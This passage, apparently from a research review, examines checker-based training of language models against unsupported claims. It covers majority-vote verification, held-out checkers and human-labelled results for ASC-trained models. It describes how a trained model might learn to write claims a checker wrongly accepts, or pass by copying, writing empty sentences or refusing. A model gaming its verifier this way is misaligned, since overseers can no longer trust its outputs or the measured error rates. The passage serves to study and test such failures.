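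Running the same checker several times can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of answers are correct and the checker accepts 90% of those. It accepts 60% of the wrong answers three times out of four, and the rest one time in 20. After one check, 56.1% of the accepted answers are correct. If the system takes the majority verdict of many checks, the wrong answers that usually pass a single check always pass, and that share falls to 50%.

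### Which protections have been tested

Once a model is trained to pass the check, a developer who relies on the checker's measured error rates has to assume that the model hasn't shifted towards the kinds of unsupported claims the checker tends to miss. The statistical bound on missed claims depends on the same assumption, because its proof requires new unsupported claims to resemble the labelled ones. The developer also has to assume that the model passes by answering the question, rather than by copying, writing empty sentences or refusing.

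One protection is to keep some checkers out of training. The Alignment Forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure afterwards. Pham and colleagues tested this by evaluating ASC with Gemma and two small checkers that they hadn't used in training. One small checker accepted a larger share of self-written sentences after training in all 20 combinations, and the other did so in 19 of them. A held-out checker can still make some of the same errors as the training checker. It also becomes less independent if the developer trains many versions and keeps the one that checker scores highest, which is a form of resampling.

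Pham and colleagues also had people label sentences without telling them which model had written each one. For Llama-3.1-8B on 250 Reddit questions, the annotators found 33.2% of the original model's self-written sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC-trained model's, a fall of about a quarter. Gemma's figures for the same model and questions fell by more than a third, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The difference between the two falls could be chance in a sample this small, but it is a reason not to rely on held-out checkers alone.

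These tests cover only models with at most 9 billion parameters, trained for a single pass over 3,689 questions. The annotators also labelled a random sample of self-written sentences, whether or not the training checker had accepted them. A more direct test would have people label only accepted sentences, comparing those written before training with those written after. If the share of unsupported sentences rose along with the reward, the model would have learned to write claims that the checker wrongly accepts.
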